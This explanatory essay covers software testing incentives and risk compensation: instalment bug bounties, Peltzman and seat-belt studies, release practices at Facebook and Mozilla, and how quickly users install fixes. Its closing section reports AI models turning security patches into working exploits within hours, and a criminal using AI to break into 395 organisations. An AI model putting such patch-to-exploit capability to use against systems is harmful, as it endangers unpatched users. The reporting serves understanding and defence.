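A programmer who is paid once for fixing the reported bug has little reason to do the extra work of fixing related ones. Bountysource, one platform the paper describes, gives funders two weeks to vote on whether to accept a solution. A shallow fix could easily pass, because the related bugs may take months to show up.

The remedy in the paper is to pay the reward for a fix in instalments. If someone later submits a fix that removes all the bugs the first one did and more, the first programmer's payments stop and the second programmer gets the rest of the money. With a reward of $1,000 in ten instalments, a programmer whose fix was replaced after three instalments would get $300. Nobody needs to read the code to run this scheme, since it only requires testing which reported bugs each fix removes.

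Such comparisons cover only the bugs that have appeared so far, so a fix that would prevent a later bug can look redundant and be discarded. One version of the scheme therefore keeps discarded fixes and tries them again when a new bug appears. In simulations, paying in instalments generally produced deeper fixes, and passing unpaid instalments on to later fixes worked better still. Single payments could also produce deep fixes, but only when rewards were low, and users then waited a long time.

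Unlike these freelancers, a software company keeps its product and will have to deal with the related bugs itself. That gives it more reason to fix the cause, though not enough in the overtime example. Shallow fixes can also lead the company to underestimate what repair costs. If it records each error as a separate defect that took a day to fix, repair will look cheap, and it may shorten its testing further. Even a well-meant fix may create new bugs. Rao and colleagues cite a study of 277 coding projects in 15 companies in which each round of fixes had a 20–50% chance of doing so.

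### Reputation, repeat sales and large customers

A vendor that releases bad software may lose customers, which can be a strong incentive to be careful even when the licence excludes all liability. Suppose a typical customer brings the payroll company $2,000 of profit a year and would have stayed for another five years, so that losing one costs the company $10,000. If each residual defect drove away only four of its thousand customers, the company's own cost per defect would rise from $10,000 to $50,000, and it would test for the full 23 weeks.

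How a vendor charges affects how soon it suffers such losses. Under a one-time licence, the customer has already paid by the time the defects appear, so the seller doesn't lose a sale until the next upgrade. A subscriber can stop paying at the next renewal. *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service* (Choudhary, 2007) examined how this difference affects a publisher's incentive to invest in quality, which earlier research had ignored. The threat of leaving is weaker with payroll software, because a customer may have years of records in one company's format.

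Reputation should give vendors the most reason to prevent defects that customers notice quickly, can trace to the vendor and care about. A wrong payslip meets all three conditions, but a security flaw often meets none until after an attack, and even then the victim may not know how the attackers got in. It's also unclear how much customers care about security flaws. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that announcing a fix for a severe flaw didn't prompt firms to install it. Firms that ignore a free fix seem unlikely to choose suppliers by how few severe flaws their products have.

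But developers also have reasons other than money to be careful. Volunteers and a non-profit foundation produce the Apache web server, the program in that study, and give it away, so they have no sales to lose. Yet Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that open-source vendors, which publish their code, released patches faster than vendors that kept theirs secret. Open-source developers may care what other programmers think of their work, and outsiders can more easily see whether a fix is any good.

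Unlike a small customer, a bank buying payroll software for 50,000 employees can test it before paying, insist on seeing the vendor's test results, and negotiate compensation in place of the standard licence terms. If the vendor sells the same version to everyone, a bakery with six employees also benefits from the bank's demands, though less so if it uses features that the bank doesn't. The bank also has little reason to ask about a flaw that would let attackers use its copy of the program to reach someone else.

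## Do people and firms take more risk when they are better protected?

The payroll company in these examples shortens its testing because it follows a formula. Researchers have looked for the same response in real people, mostly drivers, for more than fifty years. Some drivers take more risk when they are better protected, but the better studies seldom find that the extra risk cancels the benefit of the protection.

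### Peltzman's driver

The idea predates Peltzman. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a passage from the late 1930s arguing that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn how quickly they could now stop and leave correspondingly less room.

Peltzman turned this into an economic model in which drivers choose how intensely to drive, and more intense driving lets them arrive sooner. According to Robertson's (1977) summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, drivers want the extra time to earn more and weigh it against the expected cost of a crash.

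In an invented example, a commuter's expected injury costs are $600 a year if she drives slowly and $1,000 if she drives fast. Driving fast would save her time worth $300, which is less than the extra $400 in injury costs, so she drives slowly. A safety device then halves her injury costs at either speed. Driving fast now adds only $200 to them, so she speeds up. Her expected injury costs fall from $600 to $500, but they would have fallen to $300 at her old speed, so speeding up offsets 67% of the potential reduction. She is still better off with the device, but it doesn't protect pedestrians. If the danger she poses to them rises with speed in the same proportion as her own injury costs did before the device, it increases by two-thirds.

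In the mid to late 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman used economic and other conditions to predict what the death rate would have been without the rules, and the actual rate was no lower. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he found that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians and motorcyclists were killed.

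Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that he and his research assistant discovered the drivers' response only after the assistant had looked for a benefit from the rules and couldn't find any. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he made a much more cautious claim than a complete offset, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

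### The case against his numbers

Peltzman's method depends on predicting how many deaths would have occurred without the rules. If the rules cut deaths from 120 to 100, an equation that wrongly predicted 100 deaths without them would hide the whole benefit. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which includes a reply from Peltzman, Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. Peltzman's analysis over time was also inconsistent with his comparison across places.

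Robertson objected to the theory of driver behaviour as well as to the data. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981), he later analysed records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Allowing for the type and age of the vehicle, he estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Cars built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory implies that they would have more.

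Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on a richer data set and, unlike Peltzman, found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham, also using time-series data, did find some riskier driving, but the direct effect of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it.

### Seat-belt laws

American states adopted seat-belt laws in different years, starting with New York in December 1984, which allowed a cleaner test. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Its figures on how many people actually wore belts came mostly from observers who counted them at junctions.

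People are more likely to wear seat belts when driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths would make belts seem to cause deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at changes in belt use that followed from a new law. They found that belts reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. When they also included other changes in belt use, they could reproduce some earlier findings of riskier driving.

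They estimated that each additional percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives annually, while the government expected 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, it would offset between 46% and 73% of the savings the government expected. But riskier driving should also have killed more people outside cars. The gap may instead exist because cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law. They crash less often, so a belt does less for them than it would for the average driver.

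However, this test could miss some of the effect of riskier driving. About 35,000 people a year died inside cars during this period and about 5,000 outside them. A 5% rise in deaths outside cars would be only 250 a year, which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between states and years. Riskier driving can also kill the driver and passengers without harming anyone else. Deaths outside cars are useful for detecting a change in behaviour, because belts can't affect them directly, but they don't measure the whole offset.

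### Airbags and antilock brakes

Statewide figures can't show which drivers chose safer cars. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) matched survey responses from 1,307 drivers in Washington State to their accident records for 1992 to 1996. During those years, about 270 switched to a car with airbags and about 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy each device. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers were trading the added safety for faster trips.

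The data can't support much of a conclusion, although they are often cited as evidence of a large offset. The sample contained only 16 accidents in which somebody was visibly injured or worse. The central estimate was that airbags made such an accident 20% less likely, but the standard error was 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of more than a quarter.

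Winston and colleagues compared the 20% with an engineering prediction of up to 40% and inferred considerable offsetting, which would be about half of the predicted effect. But elsewhere in the paper they say engineers predicted 20% for injuries and 40% for deaths. If the 20% is compared with the injury prediction, the offset is zero. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a partial or even a complete offset, but by the same arithmetic they also cannot rule out that there was no offset.

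They also had no data on how fast anyone drove. Other researchers have watched drivers more directly. Winston and colleagues mention taxi drivers who left less room to the car in front when they had antilock brakes. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes an experiment in which drivers drove faster, followed more closely and braked later with seat belts on than without them. These results are good evidence that drivers respond to protection, but they don't measure how many crashes the response causes.

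### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Researchers who measure speed or following distance often find that protected drivers take more risk, while those who count deaths often find that the protection reduces them. Both findings can be true if the extra risk cancels only part of the protection's benefit.

People choose which car to buy and when to wear a belt, and those choices can bias the results in either direction. If careful people buy airbags, cars with airbags will have fewer crashes even if airbags don't change how anyone drives, so a simple comparison will understate how much protection increases risk-taking. If people put on belts because the road is icy, a simple comparison will overstate it.

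Maheshri and Winston, two of the researchers behind the airbag study, have since criticised most of the field in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026). They point out that people in a driving simulator face no danger, so they have no reason to trade safety against speed as they would on a real road. Police reports record only crashes, so they leave out drivers whose good brakes let them stop in time. Maheshri and Winston trust figures for whole populations more, but these can answer only some questions, because separating cause from coincidence requires something like the staggered belt laws.

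Newer driver-assistance systems show how much the choice of measure matters. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) studies accidents in Texas from 2010 to 2018. It compares otherwise similar cars with and without features such as automatic braking, which carmakers added to different versions of the same model in different years. The features cut accidents by more than half and fatal accidents by nearly two-thirds, including the effect of any change in how people drove. These estimates assume that buyers didn't choose the more expensive versions mainly for the safety features.

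In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues matched every speeding ticket issued in Israel in 2018 to the car's model, covering 6,318 models and 2.6 million cars. Models with systems that warn of a drift out of lane, a car ahead or a pedestrian had roughly 11–14% more speeding tickets, after adjusting for how many of each model were on the road, distance driven and type of car. When they added parking tickets to the analysis as a sign of willingness to break rules, the link held only for models whose drivers also got parking tickets.

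The Israeli data describe car models, not individual drivers, and the analysis didn't adjust for a car's age or power. Newer, faster cars may well have both more warning systems and more speeding tickets. Even if the systems did cause speeding, this wouldn't contradict the Texas result, because drivers could speed more and still crash less, particularly in cars that brake automatically.

### Helmets, masks and HIV drugs

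*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) found that people wearing a bicycle helmet took more risk in a computer game than people wearing a baseball cap, even though the helmet couldn't protect them from losing. Gamble and Walker told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study, and mounted the tracker on a helmet for some and a cap for the rest. Each press of a button in the game inflated a balloon and earned pretend money, which participants lost if the balloon burst. On the balloons that didn't burst, those in helmets averaged 40 presses and those in caps 31.

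The helmet couldn't protect its wearers from a bursting cartoon balloon. Gamble and Walker suggest that it made them bolder in general by bringing safety to mind without their noticing. This would matter if it held outside the laboratory, but the stakes were imaginary and nobody rode a bicycle. When other researchers timed cyclists going downhill, regular helmet users rode more cautiously without their helmets, but people who didn't normally wear one rode no faster with it on. Vertlib and colleagues also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Høye, which pooled earlier studies and found that helmets reduced injuries and that evidence of harmful side effects was limited.

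The pandemic prompted a similar worry about masks. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. People kept less distance from someone in a mask than from someone without one in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept at least as much distance in five of six field experiments.

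One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people stood when masks weren't involved. People kept that same distance from someone wearing a mask and stood further away from someone without one. Without the baseline, it would have looked as if masks made people less careful. A comparison of software teams could mislead in the same way. If a team whose product is hard to patch tests for longer than a team whose product is easy to patch, we can't tell whether the first is testing more than usual or the second less.

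In research on HIV, whether protection changes people's behaviour is a separate question from whether the protection still works. Critics of PrEP, a drug that people take to prevent HIV infection, feared that its users would stop using condoms. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, argue that changes in sexual behaviour have not made the drug less effective. One review they discuss suggests that condom use did decline, but perhaps only among men who already had sex without condoms. They support wider access to the drug and want researchers to drop the idea of risk compensation altogether, which goes further than this evidence requires. A fall in condom use is still a change in behaviour, and it may spread infections that PrEP doesn't prevent.

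In both the Israeli and the HIV research, the response may come mostly from people who were already taking risks. An average offset can hide this. If ten companies gain the ability to patch and only the two most careless cut their testing, the average cut will be small, but it will come entirely from the companies that already tested least.

### A fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim in 1982, known as risk homeostasis. He argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to maintain it. On this view, a driver who gets better brakes will speed up until driving is as dangerous as before. The offset should then be about 100%, however good the device.

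Peltzman's model doesn't imply this. Winston and colleagues show that a driver with a new airbag might take all the benefit as safety, all of it as speed, or some of each. She could also end up less safe than before. In the commuter example, the offset was 67% because of the numbers chosen, and it would have been zero if the time she saved had been worth only $150. The payroll company's offset was exactly 100% because of the shape of the testing curve, not because the company had a target level of risk.

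The evidence fits the weaker claim better. Seat belt laws reduced deaths, and so did driver-assistance systems in Texas. If drivers aimed for a fixed level of risk, they would have taken enough extra risk to cancel both reductions.

Wilde allowed that the target level of risk can change, for instance when people have more to gain from being careful. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes two American mines that rewarded workers for safety. Days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level at one mine and about 2% at the other, and the schemes showed no sign of weakening over 11 and 12 years. However, a bonus also gives workers a reason not to report an injury. A target that can change also makes the theory hard to test, because if accidents fall after a new safety rule, a defender can always say that the target fell at the same time.

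### From drivers to firms

Hedlund set out four conditions for people to compensate for a safety measure: they have to know about it, it has to affect them, they need a reason to take more risk, and they need enough freedom to do so. A driver is unlikely to respond to a stronger steering column that she has never noticed, but she will notice better brakes. Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment is evidence against the first condition, though one laboratory game is a weak basis for abandoning it.

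Hedlund was writing about individuals, so applying his conditions to a company is an inference. A company that can patch appears to meet all of them. It knows that it can patch, saves money on every defect it can repair cheaply, gains from releasing sooner, and sets the release date. We should therefore expect some compensation, but we can't estimate how much from the road studies.

Companies may respond less than drivers to better protection because more people are involved. A driver can speed up without asking anyone, but at the payroll company somebody has to change the test plan, and a reviewer may refuse to approve the release. A company also has more chances to learn from its mistakes. Most drivers go years without a serious crash, so little happens to correct a false sense of security. A company that releases a new version every month soon has a record to learn from, if customers notice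 the defects and somebody counts them.

Procedures can also make a bad decision last longer. A driver who notices she is going too fast can slow down at once, but a company that has cut its standard test may not be able to restore it quickly if it has already reassigned its testers.

The incentives differ too. A driver who relies too much on her airbag may die, whereas a manager who relies too much on patching usually faces only minor consequences at work. If the manager earns a bonus for releasing on time and another department handles the complaints, part of the burden falls on someone else even within the company. Firms also tend to calculate more than drivers do. Rojas Castro and colleagues object that risk compensation assumes people behave like the rational agents of economic theory. That objection is weaker for a company that budgets for testing and calculates what a week's delay costs.

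Direct studies of organisations are scarce. Perhaps the nearest parallel is NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where professional teams compete for money. NASCAR made its drivers wear a head and neck restraint. According to a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, which the Fraser Institute quotes, this almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose. The drivers already had a reason to go faster, and the restraint removed most of the danger to them. The payroll company similarly takes more risk when fixes get cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because racing drivers make decisions alone and at speed, with no reviewer to stop them.

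To test the inference properly, researchers would need companies that gained the ability to patch at different times, much as the states adopted seat belt laws in different years. They could then see whether each company tested less after the change, and whether its customers suffered more or less harm. Software makers' move to frequent releases comes closest to such a test, although the companies chose when to switch.

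## Did easy patching lead makers of software, games and cars to test less?

Facebook became the best-known example of a company that released software quickly and repaired it afterwards. As the company prepared to go public, Mark Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, told investors about its saying "Move fast and break things". He explained that engineers who never broke anything were probably not moving fast enough. He thought most growing companies slow down too much because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities.

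Zuckerberg didn't tell engineers to skip testing. According to *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, an account on Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth's website, the slogan warned against complacency and didn't require lower quality. Its example is Facebook's decision to open a network for college students to everyone, which might have driven the students away. Testing for bugs would not have removed that risk. But the account was written after the company dropped the slogan, when it had reason to present the slogan favorably.

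### What made breaking things tolerable

Facebook's website ran on the company's own servers, so users had no fixes to install. The changes were also small. The average Facebook engineer released 3.5 updates a week, each changing or adding about 92 lines of code, according to *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), which employees of both companies helped to write. If an update caused trouble, engineers could undo it at the push of a button.

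Facebook released new code in stages, according to InfoQ (2017). Changes went first to employees, then to 2% of the live system and then to the rest. Any fault that appeared at the employee stage stopped the release. Engineers also had to stay involved after submitting their code, which could be live within an hour. Facebook told them they were "only half done" when they submitted it.

Facebook had no separate team to test its website. Engineers tested their own changes, and a colleague had to review each one. *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, 2013) also describes extensive automated testing. Pre-release testing was therefore quick but substantial.

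Facebook had released software daily almost from the start, so there was no earlier period of long testing to compare with, and we can't say that easy repair led the company to test less. In Facebook's *Release engineering and push karma*, its first release engineer, who joined in 2008, traces the daily release to the way Zuckerberg and the early engineers set things up.

Savor and colleagues have records of failures from 2008 to 2014, a period when the engineering staff grew twentyfold. An extra 10,000 releases a month was associated with about four more critical failures, 13 more of medium priority and 61 more of low priority. They conclude that a company can manage quality without a separate testing team. But employees decided which failures to record, and the counts don't show how much users lost or how many failures longer testing would have caught.

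The same records also show a period when working faster did lower quality. From about January 2009 to July 2010, engineers produced more code and the company needed more urgent fixes. When the company then tried to improve quality, it lost some of the extra output.

Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for changing the slogan. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he told a conference of outside developers in April 2014 that Facebook had tolerated a few bugs to move faster, but that stopping to fix them had taken more time than tolerating them saved. The new slogan was "move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure).

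If he was right, Facebook had underestimated the cost of later repairs, and it eventually noticed because it was paying for them itself.

The developers in the audience had probably suffered as well, since they had built apps that could stop working when Facebook changed something. Zuckerberg promised them that the company would fix major bugs within 48 hours and would keep supporting the core parts of its platform for at least two years after changing them. Facebook called its focus on stability its most important news of the year in *f8 2014* (2014), a post about the conference. The company had presumably heard complaints before it offered these guarantees. So there may have been some moral hazard too, though Zuckerberg mentioned only Facebook's own speed. Facebook could also keep the 48-hour promise by repairing bugs faster, without testing any more than before.

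### Software that was harder to fix

Facebook's phone apps are a more useful comparison. The company couldn't easily reverse a faulty version, because it needed a distributor such as Apple to cooperate and users chose when to update. Rossi, Shibley and colleagues (2016) write in *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* that testing mattered particularly for the apps because the company could do so little after release.

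About 100 contract testers tried the apps by hand. Engineers spent five days fixing problems in each new iPhone version, then three days accepting only fixes for faults serious enough to delay the release. On Android, around three million outside users could get a new test version every day. An even earlier version, which went to tens of thousands of people, crashed about ten times as often as the finished app.

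So the same company tested more heavily where repair was harder, as the release-timing model predicts. The model also predicts that more defects remain where repair is easier. The records fit that too, because medium- and low-priority problems rose more steeply with the number of changes across the company's software as a whole than in the apps.

Ease of repair wasn't the only difference, however. The Android app had to run on hundreds of kinds of device, so it would have needed more testing even if Facebook could have fixed it immediately. And even after the apps were released, engineers could often switch off a faulty new feature from the company's servers.

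Facebook later shortened the time between releases of the apps from four weeks to two, and then to one for Android. Rossi and colleagues found no change in the crash rate at either step. They suggest that frequent releases may even help by giving engineers less reason to rush, since an engineer who misses a weekly deadline waits only a week for the next one. Code submitted on the last day before a deadline tended to need more corrections, probably because engineers had rushed it.

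But the company also improved its testing during these years. It built many new testing tools in 2015 and 2016, and the release team believed it had become stricter about which faults should hold up a release. The crash rate might have risen without these changes.

OANDA, the other company in Savor and colleagues' study, runs a currency trading system and had about 80 engineers. It updated its own system continuously, but it also supplied the software to several large banks that didn't allow continuous updates. Each release for a bank contained thousands of changes and received much more testing than a single change to OANDA's own system. The banks' customers had to put up with irritating bugs for many months.

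This comparison is cleaner than the one between Facebook's website and its apps because the software was the same. But more testing per release doesn't necessarily mean more testing per change. If engineers spent 1,000 hours testing a release with 4,000 changes, that averages 15 minutes per change, which may be less than they would have spent on a change released alone. Savor and colleagues don't report how many hours engineers spent testing.

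OANDA also had a failure that cost it a significant amount of money within seconds. It could reverse an update quickly, but no reversal would have been quick enough to prevent the loss. An automated test had caught the bug before release, but the engineers ignored the result because their tests raised so many false alarms. Senior managers first wanted to add a separate testing team and more approvals. The engineers persuaded them to improve the automated tests instead and to use the results when deciding whether to release.

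### Firefox's six-week releases

Mozilla's Firefox browser allows a clearer before-and-after comparison. Until March 2011, Mozilla released a major version about once a year. It then switched to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome, which already had a fast release schedule and was taking Firefox's users.

Each version still spent at least 18 weeks in testing, with six weeks in each of three test channels, before it reached the general public. Mozilla could publish every six weeks because several versions were in testing at once. By a 2011 estimate, the first channel had 100,000 users, the second 1 million and the third 10 million, compared with more than 100 million for the finished browser. A Mozilla engineer later gave lower figures of 25,000 for the first channel and 1.2 million for the third, but even these are far more testers than most companies could recruit.

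Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, compared Firefox versions from 2010 and 2011, using the crash reports that Firefox sends to Mozilla and the bugs that testers linked to them. Because a version that stays current for longer collects more bug reports, they divided the number of bugs by the days until the next version came out. On this measure, the yearly and six-weekly versions did not differ significantly. But the data covered only five major six-weekly versions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

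Mozilla fixed bugs faster after the switch, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but it fixed a smaller share of them. Engineers fixed at least half the bugs found after release for almost all the older versions, but fewer than half for every newer one. One Mozilla engineer explained that some bugs take weeks of careful work, and that fixes for the hard ones now moved to later versions.

Timing may have exaggerated both results. The crash data ended in December 2011, a day after Firefox 9 came out, so engineers had probably had less time to fix bugs in the newest versions. A bug that would take 200 days to fix might still have been open when the researchers counted, which would have lowered the share of bugs fixed without lengthening the median fixing time.

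When the newer versions of Firefox crashed, they had also typically been running for less time, 6 minutes compared with 11 before. The number of crashes a day did not differ significantly. One engineer thought the earlier crashes came largely from unrelated changes in Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule. Another suspected they came from combining many separate strands of work, which Mozilla did more often under the new schedule.

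In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied testing directly, using the results of 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests from 2006 to 2012. People, many of them volunteers, carried out about 90% of these tests by hand. In one test, the tester visits two websites, clicks Back twice and Forward twice, and checks that the right pages appear.

| | Yearly releases | Six-weekly releases |
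|---|---|---|
| Test runs a day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Testers a day (median) | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Test runs per major version | Mostly 35,000–50,000 | Usually under 9,000 |
| Different tests per major version | Up to almost 1,100 | 270 at first, later about 100 |
| Operating systems per major version | 12–17 | Mostly 9 |

Testers did more each day but covered less of the browser. Each major version received far fewer test runs, but Mozilla was now publishing almost nine versions a year. At 9,000 runs each, that would come to about 78,000 runs a year, so the total amount of manual testing may well have increased. Whether Mozilla tested less therefore depends on whether testing is measured per version or per year.

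A Mozilla engineer told Mäntylä and colleagues that his team had "to cut the fat" to survive the new schedule. The team concentrated on features prone to failure and spent less time on older ones. He saw this as a strength because testers could examine a few areas in depth. But if a rarely tested feature broke, users would be more likely to discover it.

He was more worried about losing volunteers. In all, 6,010 people tested the yearly versions, while only 105 tested the six-weekly ones. The six-weekly figure covers little more than a year, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but the fall is still very large. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to compensate. Contractors couldn't reproduce the variety of machines and habits among ordinary users, and the engineer said that Mozilla often didn't hear about problems until after release, "in effect turning our release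 early adopters into beta testers". This is the clearest sign in either study that some defect-finding moved from before release to after it.

It is much less clear that easy patching caused the move. Mozilla could already patch Firefox under the old schedule, when it published minor versions with fixes about every four weeks. In 2011 it mainly changed how often it released new features, and it did so under pressure from Chrome. The studies are better evidence of how frequent releases affect testing than of how easy patching does.

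Other things changed at the same time. One engineer described Firefox 4 as "a crisis time" for Mozilla, and the average number of active developers rose from 145 a month to 227. Neither study measured the thousands of automated tests that Mozilla ran whenever a developer submitted code, so some of the narrowing may reflect automation. Manual testing of foreign-language versions almost disappeared, for instance, but the engineer said automated tests covered more languages than before.

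Evidence from other companies doesn't settle the matter. Khomh and colleagues mention that Escrow.com reported 70% fewer defects after moving to a new release every two weeks, but it reorganised its teams and adopted several other practices at the same time. An earlier comparison found that Firefox, on its old schedule, fixed bugs 16 days sooner than Chrome, which released more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Mäntylä and colleagues also reviewed the research on rapid release and found that it was used even in fields that need high reliability, but that few studies had data on its supposed benefits and drawbacks.

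### Console games and cars

Games and cars could in principle provide clearer evidence, because their makers once had almost no cheap way to fix products they had sold. Bugs in a cartridge game were permanent, and a car with faulty software had to go back to the garage. Later consoles could download fixes, and some carmakers can now update their cars remotely. But the evidence on how this affected testing is mostly anecdotal.

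Many games now have a patch on the day they go on sale. This could mean that the studio stopped testing too early, or that it tested for longer. A factory has to press and ship the discs well before the release date. Testing during those weeks would be of little use if the studio could no longer change the game. A patch lets the studio keep testing and fix what it finds before anyone plays.

*Cyberpunk 2077* is the best-known case of a studio relying too much on a release-day update. The Polish company CD Projekt released the game in December 2020, and it ran so badly on older consoles that Sony withdrew it from its online store about a week later. Marcin Iwiński, a co-founder, said the following month that the company's tests had missed many of the problems players met, and that it had believed the update would fix the game. This sounds more like overestimating what an update could fix than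 moral hazard, since the company also suffered from refunds and lost sales. But it is one anecdote, and a founder who is apologising has reason to describe the failure as an honest mistake.

The usual example from cars makes patching look better. In May 2018 the magazine *Consumer Reports* found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour, which was unusually long. Tesla changed the braking software remotely, and before the end of the month the magazine measured 133 feet. Owners didn't have to visit a garage, but they had already been driving the cars, and a magazine rather than Tesla had drawn attention to the problem.

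Neither story shows whether the company would have tested more if repair had been harder. Famous cases are also a poor sample, because people remember disasters and dramatic rescues but not the thousands of games and cars that needed only small corrections. Remote updates give carmakers much less reason to cut testing of physical parts than of software, because an update can change how the brakes are controlled but can't replace a faulty brake hose.

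### Faster coding with AI

AI tools that write code can lead a team to test each change less without ever deciding to. Suppose the payroll company's staff have 100 hours a week for reviewing and testing, and its programmers produce 20 changes a week, so each change gets five hours. If AI tools double the number of changes and nothing else improves, each gets two and a half hours. More defects will then probably reach customers, even though nobody has relied on patching. If AI also takes over some of the reviewing and testing, fewer defects could reach them.

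DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers for its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Greater use of AI was associated with delivering more software, but also with less stable releases, meaning more that failed or needed unplanned rework. In the previous year's survey, it was associated with lower output and lower stability. Teams may have learned to produce more with AI before they learned to check the results.

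These associations come from people's reports about their own teams, and they don't show that anyone tested less. Releases might also have become less stable because AI made each change larger, or because teams already under pressure adopted the tools first. Still, the pattern resembles Facebook's in 2009 and 2010, when engineers produced more code and the company needed more urgent fixes.

Facebook recovered partly by spending heavily on automated checks. According to Savor and colleagues, about 5% of its engineers worked on the tools for testing and releasing software. OANDA, which was much smaller, needed 15%. A small company that adopts AI coding tools can increase its output almost at once, but may find it much harder to spare that share of its staff to build the checks.

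## How many users install the fixes, and how soon?

A fix protects only the customers who install it. The payroll company may correct its overtime rule in a day, but a bookkeeper who ignores the update for six months will keep miscalculating wages all that time. If the update fixes a security flaw, her delay also gives attackers time to exploit it, and they often learn about the flaw from the fix itself.

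### The dates of one flaw

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities From Months*, a set of serious flaws known as PHP2Shell went unnoticed in its code for more than ten years. In October 2026 one researcher found them in a week with the help of AI. A cloud provider recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released a patch. The first reported attack attempts after the flaws became public came within 19 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

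Even these dates are uncertain. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, puts the first attempts four days before disclosure but only 12 hours before the fix. Both accounts could be right if the corrected code was public some days before the official release.

Two other dates that matter are when half of users have installed the patch and when nearly all of them have. It is too soon to give either date for PHP2Shell. For older flaws, both usually came long after the patch was released, and for many the second never came.

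### What a patch gives away

Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one and see what changed. Suppose an update to the payroll program adds a single check that anyone opening a payslip works for the employer that issued it. An attacker who notices the check learns that older copies will show payslips to strangers. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* likens this to a game of spot the difference. Security researchers use "n-day" for a flaw that the maker has fixed but some users haven't yet patched, and "zero-day" for a flaw that has no fix yet.

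Finding what a patch had changed and building an attack from it used to take experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. They work at the AI company Anthropic and tested how quickly its models could build attacks from patches. The strongest model, Mythos Preview, turned eight of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had typically made these fixes public 19 days before releasing them to users. Mythos Preview also succeeded with eight of 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

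Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used one component of Firefox instead of the whole browser. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. But people outside the company have had similar results. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a security researcher describes using AI to turn a patch for Drupal, a program for running websites, into a working attack in 51 minutes. A person had to step in when the AI got stuck. The researcher estimated that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

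Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a criminal who started work four days after an August 2026 security notice about PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. With AI automating much of the work, the attacker broke into a first victim in under four hours and eventually into 395 organisations. The attacker gained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 of them, which limited the damage.

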